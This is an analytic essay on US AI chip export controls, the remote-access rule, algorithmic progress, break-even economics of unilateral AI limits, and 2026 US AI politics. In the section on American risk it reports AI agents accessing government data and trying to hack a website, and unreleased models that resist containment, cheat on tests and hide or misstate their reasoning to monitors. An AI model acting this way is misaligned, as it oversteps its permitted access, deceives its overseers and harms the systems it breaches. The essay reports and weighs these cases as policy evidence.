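A chip's designer, owner and location can each come under a different government. For example, Nvidia might design a chip in California, TSMC might make it in Taiwan, and a Singaporean company might buy it and install it in a Malaysian data centre. A Chinese developer could then rent computing power over the internet without owning the chip or bringing it into China. Figures on who designs chips are therefore a poor guide to who can use them.

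*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in a sample of large clusters, and China about 15 per cent. The sample covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. If most of the world's capacity is in the United States, export controls can't limit most of it, because those chips aren't exported. Congress could limit that capacity through ordinary domestic law but has not done so.

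### American law and foreign-made goods

Most AI chips reach foreign buyers without passing through the United States. To control them, the United States uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends its export law to certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains that each version of the rule tests both the product and its destination, user or use.

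Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and asks TSMC to make it. TSMC would need a licence from the US government before it could deliver the chip from Taiwan, even though no American company is party to the deal. It would need the licence because its factory uses American machines, the chip is powerful enough to meet the product test, and the customer is Chinese.

The licence would come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. In December 2024 the bureau added versions of the rule for chipmaking equipment and put new controls on high-bandwidth memory. It also added 140 companies in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. Faegre Drinker (2024), another law firm, points out that the equipment rule can cover a foreign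 machine merely because it contains a part from a plant with American-derived equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such equipment, so the rule as written could apply to almost any modern chipmaking machine. However, the United States exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other states that it trusted to run their own controls. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would press those states to tighten their controls.

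American officials have no police powers in Taiwan or the Netherlands. Companies there comply because they could otherwise lose American parts, software and customers, much as Toshiba's sales to the Soviet Union put its American business at risk. The American government can also impose fines. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made drives covered by the rule to Huawei.

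Licences can restrict who receives a chip and what the buyer does with it. Officials verify compliance through end-use checks, in which they visit the buyer, with the host government's permission, and look for the goods. They can discover that a server is missing, but they cannot easily tell what a server was computing a month earlier.

A chip factory may also misjudge who its customer is. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had used other companies to obtain more than two million AI processors from TSMC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) tightened the procedure by requiring chip factories and packagers to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could establish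 otherwise by approved routes. The change was sensible, but it did not recover the processors Huawei had already obtained.

### The November 2026 rule

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to end this. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

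The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after buying the chips. Centres already serving one have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users, are exempt.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, a small cluster. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its maximum, the cluster would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, a common legal threshold for a frontier training run.

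The limit applies to each data centre, or to several that operate as one. A customer could stay within it by renting 700 chips at each of forty unconnected sites. At present that would be a poor way to train a frontier model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Barnett warns that researchers are improving methods of distributed training, which spread one run across separate clusters. As those methods improve, unconnected sites would become more useful for training frontier models.

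The bureau also singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries where buyers are unusually likely to pass chips on. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there unless the chips are for a company with American headquarters or an American parent and the exporter files reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs permission to build a cluster that an American competitor could build in Malaysia without it. The rule restricts who controls computing power in these countries more than how much they can have.

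In the rule, the bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion, saying it will watch for them and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. This is a fairly plain form of coercive hegemony, but the rule's stated purpose is to protect American national security, and it sets no limit on what American developers may train. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) repeats that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commerce.

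Singapore's government answered that the country was a trusted business hub and did not condone companies using their links with it to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It also said it was discussing the details with American officials. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) notes that the rule gives no evidence specific to each of the five countries to explain why they were chosen. The rule was issued during an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of breaking the chip controls, but it doesn't mention the case. It is too early to know whether the rule will reduce diversion.

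### Chips that a refusal to sell cannot reach

Supply controls work best against new, very large clusters. Performing 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s at the speed assumed above. A developer has to place large orders to get that many chips, and the finished cluster uses around 40 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide. Chips also wear out and become outdated, so a country that cannot buy replacements will fall further behind the frontier each year.

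Controls have much less effect on chips that buyers already hold. Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips, which come from a few factories, than to find chips that distributors have already sold. New chips could contain a mechanism that reports their location and disables them if they fail to report it. This would restore some of the surveillance that a seller loses at the sale, but it would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

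Smuggling adds to the hidden stock of chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. With a range that wide, a government cannot know how many chips its rival has, or whether its limits are working. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. That would be only about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

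The controls do not stop Chinese production either. Huawei's factory partner, SMIC, makes advanced processors with the older lithography machines, but they cost more to make and more of them are defective. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 units of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that, even on assumptions generous to Huawei, its output would provide about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026.

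If Washington wants American companies to stay ahead, a rival with 4 per cent of Nvidia's output looks like a success. But a 910C has roughly four-fifths of an H100's speed on paper. If Huawei met its plan for 2026, that year's output would be equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, enough for sixteen clusters that could each perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. The chips smuggled in 2024 might supply another four or five clusters. In practice, many of these chips serve customers instead of training models, and owners scatter them among many sites. Still, AI restraint requires keeping a rival below a fixed level, which is much harder than keeping it behind.

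### A fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve

In August 2026, Barnett examined how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. The paper starts from a possible system of restraint in which states forbid training runs above a set amount of compute, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and let inspectors verify that rivals do the same. It lists fifteen developments that could defeat such a system, from untracked chips to a war between the United States and China. Barnett classes several as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress.

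Algorithmic progress means better ways of training, which produce the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a capability takes C operations now and the factor is g, then after t years it takes

C / g^t

The table applies the two extreme rates to a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today. It shows how many chips a developer would need to train the system in 100 days.

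| Years from now | Operations at 3× a year | H100s | Operations at 60× a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 480 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 4.6 × 10^20 | Less than one |

The November rule lets a Chinese company rent the equivalent of 760 H100s at one site without triggering the licence requirement for data centres. At the slower rate, it would take a little over three years before a cluster of that size could train today's 10^26 system in 100 days. At the faster rate, it would take about eleven months. A government could keep lowering its limit, but each reduction would bring smaller clusters and a larger number of ordinary users under control.

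The slower rate is a safer guide to what small clusters will be able to do, because many improvements depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures: a new design might make a very large training run four times as efficient and a tiny one only 1.1 times as efficient. A rate measured on the largest runs would then exaggerate how soon somebody could do the same with eight chips, so the bottom right of the table is not a forecast.

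Even so, the starting point may be lower than most people had assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used considerably less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 can miss some very capable models, and that the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). By the formula above, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 25 months of algorithmic progress at the slower rate and seven months at the faster one.

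On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Some of these agreements assume that developers can safely publish better algorithms because inspectors will be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the largest ones may have used more than 10^26. He is right about the wording, and the strongest systems may still need clusters that are easy to find. But a limit on only the largest training runs would not have covered many frontier models.

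Kaplan's article discusses a different kind of limit, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the month before. Developers would commit not to go below a certain pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model predicts text, until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Better algorithms would not weaken this limit, because it applies to the result of training rather than the compute used. One drawback is that it misses whatever a model learns later, during reinforcement learning. It is also of little use to a hegemon acting alone, because an exporter can count the chips it ships but cannot measure the loss of a model in somebody else's data centre.

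Barnett concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on AI research as well. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so governments could track them and interview them about their work. A state needs a rival's permission to do this in the rival's territory, which is one reason Barnett regards restraint as an international undertaking. Tracking people will not help much if AI systems come to do most of the research.

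### Copied models and the order of June 2026

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with a few suitable chips can use the model, and no state can recall the copies. Even if the developer never publishes them, deletion is hard to verify because training leaves copies on many machines. Chip controls can still limit how many copies a user runs at once, which helps against dangers that depend on large numbers of AI agents but does little against those a single copy could cause.

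Models that stay on a company's own servers are easier to control. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern, but that the company understood officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking. The company had examined a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

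Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign, so it switched off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the restrictions were the first US export controls on an AI model rather than on chips. The department lifted them on 30 June after reviewing its concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

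Competitors saw an opportunity in the order. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls."

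Graylin and Rosenwasser present all three announcements as responses to the order. The advertising may have been, but a competitive model takes time to train, so Z.ai must have been developing GLM-5.2 long before. The episode is better evidence of the limits of the department's power. Within hours, one letter from the department removed two of the world's most capable models from every country, but it had no way to withdraw GLM-5.2 from anyone. Washington can restrain the release of the most dangerous model without a treaty if the model belongs to an American company that has kept its weights private. However, each use of this power gives foreign customers another reason to choose a model that nobody can switch off.

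### Did the controls speed up substitution or preserve a lead?

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the chip controls backfired in a similar way. They argue that the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed after three years of tightening because the controls forced China to develop cheaper methods and its own supplies. They report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open models made up under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. They also note that the controls do not affect the industries where China leads, such as rare earths, which it could withhold in return.

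The OpenRouter figures show that Chinese models have become popular with developers who compare providers, many of whom care a lot about price. The figures exclude companies that buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and they don't show that chip controls caused the change. Chinese laboratories would have wanted more efficient methods even without the controls, because these save money however many chips a laboratory has.

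The chip market provides better evidence of substitution. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Huang has an obvious interest in looser controls, but Huawei has undoubtedly gained customers who would have preferred Nvidia. When the United States later allowed limited sales of the H200, a chip better than anything China makes, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it. This shows how firmly the government wants an independent industry, and suggests that selling China more chips would not have removed that goal, which was already national policy in 2015, years before the main controls.

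Whether the controls preserved an American lead depends on what China would have had without them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. With access to TSMC and unlimited purchases from Nvidia, Chinese companies would surely have built much larger clusters. Chinese models came close to the American frontier despite the controls, but the controls may still have slowed them.

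Both effects can be real and arrive at different times. Suppose a country would buy 100 units of computing power a year if it could. Controls cut it off, and it builds its own industry, which produces 10 units in the first year and doubles its output every year. Assume also that it builds the industry only because of the controls. Its yearly supply passes 100 units only in the fifth year, and its accumulated total overtakes what it would have bought only in the sixth. By then the hegemon has permanently lost its influence. Slower growth would postpone that date, and smuggling would bring it forward.

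That exchange suits a government that expects the contest over AI to end within five years much better than one that hopes to uphold limits for decades. The years gained also help competition more than restraint, because other countries keep learning from American research in the meantime, and even a country with few chips can do more with each one. Export licences cannot slow research in the United States' own laboratories, which would be necessary to hold a limit steady.

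## Would limits be worth their cost to the United States alone?

Congress has not passed a law limiting what American laboratories may develop. Olson's test for whether such limits would serve the country's own interest must also include the cost of enforcing them abroad.

### A break-even calculation

The main gain is a lower chance of catastrophe. Write Δp for the amount by which limits reduce that chance, L for what the catastrophe would cost Americans, and C for the total cost of the limits to the United States. The limits pay if

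Δp × L > C

American agencies usually value an avoided death at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, a catastrophe that killed all 340 million Americans would put L at $3,400 trillion, or nearly 120 years of national output. Nobody could pay that much, but this is the normal way to value a precaution when the change in risk is small.

The costs are harder to estimate, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose the country gives up 4 per cent of its output each year for ten years because AI improves more slowly, loses another 0.8 per cent through weaker exports and extra defence spending, and spends 0.2 per cent on inspectors, export officers and pressure on other states. The total is 5 per cent of output a year, or about $14.5 trillion over the decade. Policing is the smallest of these costs, as it was for Britain during its campaign against the slave trade.

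| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe (percentage points) | Net gain if it would kill all Americans, $tn | Net gain if it would kill one in ten, $tn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −11.1 | −14.2 |
| 0.5 | +2.5 | −12.8 |
| 1 | +19.5 | −11.1 |
| 5 | +155.5 | +2.5 |

The limits break even if they reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 0.43 percentage points, assuming it would kill everyone, or by 4.3 points if it would kill one person in ten. Doubling the cost doubles both figures. The cost could easily be higher, particularly if the country never made up the lost growth. Limits that slowed growth by one percentage point for a decade and left the economy permanently a tenth smaller would cost about $85 trillion, discounted at 3 per cent a year, and would have to cut the risk of extinction by 2.5 points to break even.

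Someone who thinks advanced AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone will find these thresholds low, while someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand will find them impossible to reach. Reasonable disagreement about the economic costs has much less effect than disagreement about the danger on whether limits would be worth their cost to the United States alone.

Even if limits were worth their cost to the United States alone, it would not make them strict enough for everyone else. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so if every life counts equally, it gets about a twenty-fifth of the benefit of each further step. It would stop tightening them once the next step cost it more than that share. Olson's problem of the payer who stops too soon is severe here because the benefit is spread so widely.

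### What a selfish society should spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones made a more careful version of this calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He asked how much a society should spend on reducing the risk if it cared only about people already alive. His answer is unusually relevant to Olson's test, which also leaves out benefits to anyone but the payer.

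He started with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those it threatened. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head of about $85,000.

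In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. In his baseline, the risk is 1 per cent and comes at the end of ten years. Even unlimited spending could remove only half of the risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 per cent of its output every year for the decade.

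| Change from the baseline | Best share of output to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Society also values one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, including a risk from zero to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs, but zero in 33 per cent.

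Those zeros follow a simple rule. Let ξ be the fraction of the removable risk that one year's output would eliminate, T the number of years available, and W the value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of output. Spending is worthwhile, approximately, only if

ξ × T × W > 1

In the baseline, a person's remaining life after the decade is worth about 120 years of consumption. Half of a 1 per cent risk is removable, so W is 0.005 × 120 = 0.6 and the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the left side falls to 0.3 and society should spend nothing.

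If the United States acts alone and can affect only a fraction of the removable risk, because the rest lies in laboratories abroad, the left side of the rule shrinks in proportion. Spending stops being worthwhile once that fraction drops below a third, or about a quarter under Jones's exact formula. The spending could therefore not be worthwhile for the United States alone, even though it would be well worth it for a group of countries that could affect all of the risk.

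Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also reached a high figure with a different model. They found that a government acting for the whole of society would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if it accepted the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimates of around 1 per cent. But they assumed that the payment would remove the danger completely, which no known policy can do.

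These results hold across a wide range of assumptions, so they are good evidence that current efforts are too small. They are weaker evidence for limits on AI, because Jones assumed that AI development would go ahead and asked how much to spend on making it safer. He didn't count the benefits that people lose when development slows.

### The price of waiting

Jones examined those benefits in separate work, which he also covered in a 2025 presentation. He supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carry a one-time chance of killing everyone, and asked how large a chance people should accept. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them. They should accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction if it loses value slowly (logarithmic utility), but only 2 per cent or less if it loses value somewhat faster, because people who are already comfortable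 then gain more from extra years of life than from extra consumption.

That result reverses if medical progress from AI also halves death rates. Even the more cautious people in the model should then accept a 25 per cent risk, because it makes little difference to someone who expects to die of cancer whether AI or the cancer kills them.

The deaths that advanced AI could prevent may be the best selfish argument against a long pause. About three million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, each year of delay would mean about 1.5 million more deaths, or 0.45 per cent of the population. To save as many people as it lost, each year of delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.45 percentage points. The true threshold is lower, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while extinction would also kill the young. It is lower still if the cures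 would take many years to arrive even without a pause, or if limits on the most capable general systems did not apply to medical AI.

Jones's comparison was also between developing AI and never developing it. Limits that last a few years only delay the benefits, so a country should be willing to adopt them at risks well below those at which it would give up AI entirely.

### How much of the danger is American?

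American laws can reach a large part of the risk if American laboratories create it, and there is good reason to think they currently do. In the sample described earlier, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters, and the incidents that alarmed Washington in 2026 came from American systems. In September, for example, OpenAI's agents gained access to data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website, Nextgov reported that month.

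The most worrying evidence concerns unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that these models were far more powerful than public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Training that rewards a model for passing tests also makes it better at cheating on them. Some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed that the unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

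Mills's sources are anonymous, and alarmed people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied the problem in the replies she quotes. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. If that is right, a law that covered only public releases would miss part of the danger, since a company could keep using in its own research a model it considered too dangerous to sell.

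Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 2 per cent, with 1.4 points coming from American developers and 0.6 from foreign developers. Domestic rules that removed half of the American part would lower the total by 0.7 points, more than the 0.43 needed to break even. The rules would still be worthwhile if foreign developers offset a third of that reduction, but not if they offset half. Without limits at home, enforcement abroad that removed half of the foreign part would lower the total by only 0.3 points.

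The American share will probably shrink as other countries catch up, so domestic rules would do the most good if Congress adopted them early. Even early rules would not hold the risk down indefinitely, because the foreign share would keep growing.

### The leader has the most to lose

Realist scholars of international relations hold that a government judges an agreement partly by whether its rivals gain more than it does, which is known as the relative-gains problem. On this view, the United States is unlikely to propose limits on AI because it is ahead. It would have to risk the advantage it expects from winning, while a country in second place would gain some safety by giving up a race it may lose.

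To include this in the test, let G be the value of staying first and q the amount by which limits reduce the chance of doing so. The limits now pay only if

Δp × L > C + q × G

Suppose limits lower the American chance of staying first by 30 percentage points. If the lead is worth one year's output, this adds $8.7 trillion to the cost of limits and raises the break-even reduction in risk from 0.43 to 0.68 percentage points, which is a real but not decisive difference. If the government instead believes that a rival with superior AI could dominate the United States, and that this would be as bad as losing a tenth of the population, the value of the lead, G, is $340 trillion and the break-even point rises to 3.4 percentage points. The objection is therefore strongest for people who regard coming second as a catastrophe in itself.

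A lead can also reduce what a country loses by restraining itself. A country two years ahead could spend one of those years on safety and still be first. Limits that slowed both countries equally would leave q close to zero. The relative-gains objection is therefore much stronger against an American pause than against limits that the United States could also impose on its rivals. This difference gives Washington a selfish reason to prefer enforcement to self-restraint, even though the calculation above suggests that self-restraint would at present remove more of the danger.

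President Trump has made both parts of the objection. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes his remarks in Ireland on 13 September. He wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins", and he complained that unnamed "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details. In the formula, his views amount to a very high G and a Δp close to zero, and almost no limit could pass with those values.

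He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. That could be true if the main danger were a reckless or hostile rival. It is less convincing when the leading country's own laboratories have trouble controlling their models, because winning would not solve that problem unless the winner then slowed down.

### What Washington has been willing to pay

A government's policies give some indication of the values it actually uses. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July under the title *Winning the Race*, called for less regulation, faster construction and more exports of American AI. It also proposed government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and research into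 how models work and how to control them, but it did not propose a limit on what developers could build.

The administration also tried to stop states from limiting AI. In November 2025 the president asked Congress for a single federal standard and warned that "overregulation by the States" was threatening growth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). The White House sent Congress a framework for AI law in March 2026 that also began with keeping the states out, according to Kim's *The White House has a plan for AI regulation* (2026). State legislators from both parties kept passing rules anyway.

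In June 2026 the White House took a step towards oversight. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) describes an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for security risks before their release, if the developers agree. DWT (2026), a law firm, points out that the order expressly rules out any intention to create mandatory licensing. The president had postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he was concerned that the policy might weaken America's technological edge. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the final text cut the review period from 90 days to 30. The White House apparently would not accept another sixty days of voluntary review, which suggests that it gave very little weight to the risk, a great deal to the lead, or both.

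By September the pressure for limits had grown. On the 12th Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. On the 29th the president and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord asks for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent directors. The president called it "morally binding", but no law backs it. At the same event he endorsed rapid data centre expansion, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

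On 3 December the task force that oversees the accord agreed on deadlines with the companies (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Standards for controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Auditors could produce much better information about the danger, but the accord does not require a company to stop if an auditor finds a model unsafe, so it falls well short of AI restraint.

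### Unable or unwilling?

Kindleberger thought that the world economy collapsed in the 1930s because Britain was no longer able to stabilise it and the United States was unwilling to. The two failures look alike from outside, but a leader that is unable to act needs allies or resources, while one that is unwilling needs a reason to act.

The United States is able to limit AI development at home, and what it lacks is mainly the will. Most of the leading developers and their largest data centres are within reach of its courts, and in June 2026 a single letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two frontier models within hours. Congress could require licences for large training runs or for the internal use of dangerous models. Regulators would still have to learn how to judge whether a model was safe, which the companies also find difficult, but a government can forbid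 a training run without solving that problem. The United States has only a partial ability to impose limits abroad, for the reasons already seen in the chip supply.

Olson's theory helps to explain this. Limits could be worth many times their cost to the country and still not be worth it to the people who decide. The benefits would be spread over 340 million Americans, each with a small stake and little reason to campaign. Olson called such a group latent. The losses would fall heavily on a handful of companies, their investors and an administration that has tied its reputation to American dominance in AI. Jones makes the related point that AI laboratories do not pay for the risks their decisions impose on everyone else. He raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

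Congress lacked the president's agreement, and *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) also found little agreement among lawmakers themselves that September about what to do. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but feared losing the lead to China. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, wanted decisive action to slow development. Neither offered concrete proposals. A bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models had already stalled by August, when the president said that Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry 'Out of Business'*).

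### Would an incident change the calculation?

A serious accident would raise the government's estimate of the danger, and therefore of the value of limits. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged in mid-September that major AI safety legislation was unlikely until such an incident occurred.

Basu describes the weeks before the accord as the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. A *New York Times* report published on the day of the signing said that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The administration went from dismissing the concerns to sponsoring an agreement in just over two weeks. So incidents can change policy quickly, but these led only to voluntary self-policing.

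A worse incident might lead to binding rules, but much would depend on who seemed responsible. If an American model caused the harm, voters would probably demand limits on American companies. If a Chinese model did, voters' fear could instead strengthen the case for racing ahead. Waiting for an incident to prompt rules is also a poor plan, because the harm the rules are meant to prevent may be irreversible.

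### Do the companies want binding rules?

Companies that oppose a unilateral pause can sensibly support a law that binds them all. Such a law would solve the problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause alone, at least with respect to American competitors. Amodei signed the September accord but told reporters it was only "a start". In November Altman said a proposal for industry-wide limits by OpenAI's chief scientist was the most important thing the company had published in some time.

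It is hard to know how much weight to give this support, because a chief executive who asks for limits gives up nothing until a particular bill is close to passing. Basu reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for a public share sale, set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could make confident safety decisions, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety.

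The president's allies have the opposite suspicion and dismiss the warnings as exaggerated or self-serving, Garekar notes. Strict rules can protect established companies from new competitors. But the warnings also go against the companies' interest in appearing safe to customers, which makes them more credible than the usual lobbying. So far the warnings have affected the debate more than the law. David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, treated the accord as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

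### What elections could do

Voters have changed the balance of power more than the companies have. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. The party is preparing many bills on AI and data centres for January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) adds that the bills would require independent testing of advanced systems.

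What voters wanted is less certain. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Lori Trahan argues that they endorsed guardrails on AI, but she is a Democratic member of Congress with an interest in reading the result that way. The publication that carried her essay also published a poll, with a headline saying that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises an article by the technology journalist Casey Newton, describes mixed motives: high prices, a conflict with Iran, corruption and anger at the administration's closeness to the technology industry. Much of the anger about AI concerned data centres, which voters banned or restricted in at least 38 places. People who object to a data centre's electricity and water use may not mind if it is built elsewhere.

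Even so, the vote weakens the view that industry money will always defeat a scattered public. Newton found that pro-AI political committees and Musk, who spent nearly half a billion dollars, got almost nothing for it. The British abolitionists also showed that a committed minority can decide policy when elections are close, so AI does not have to be the top issue for most Americans, only for enough voters in competitive districts.

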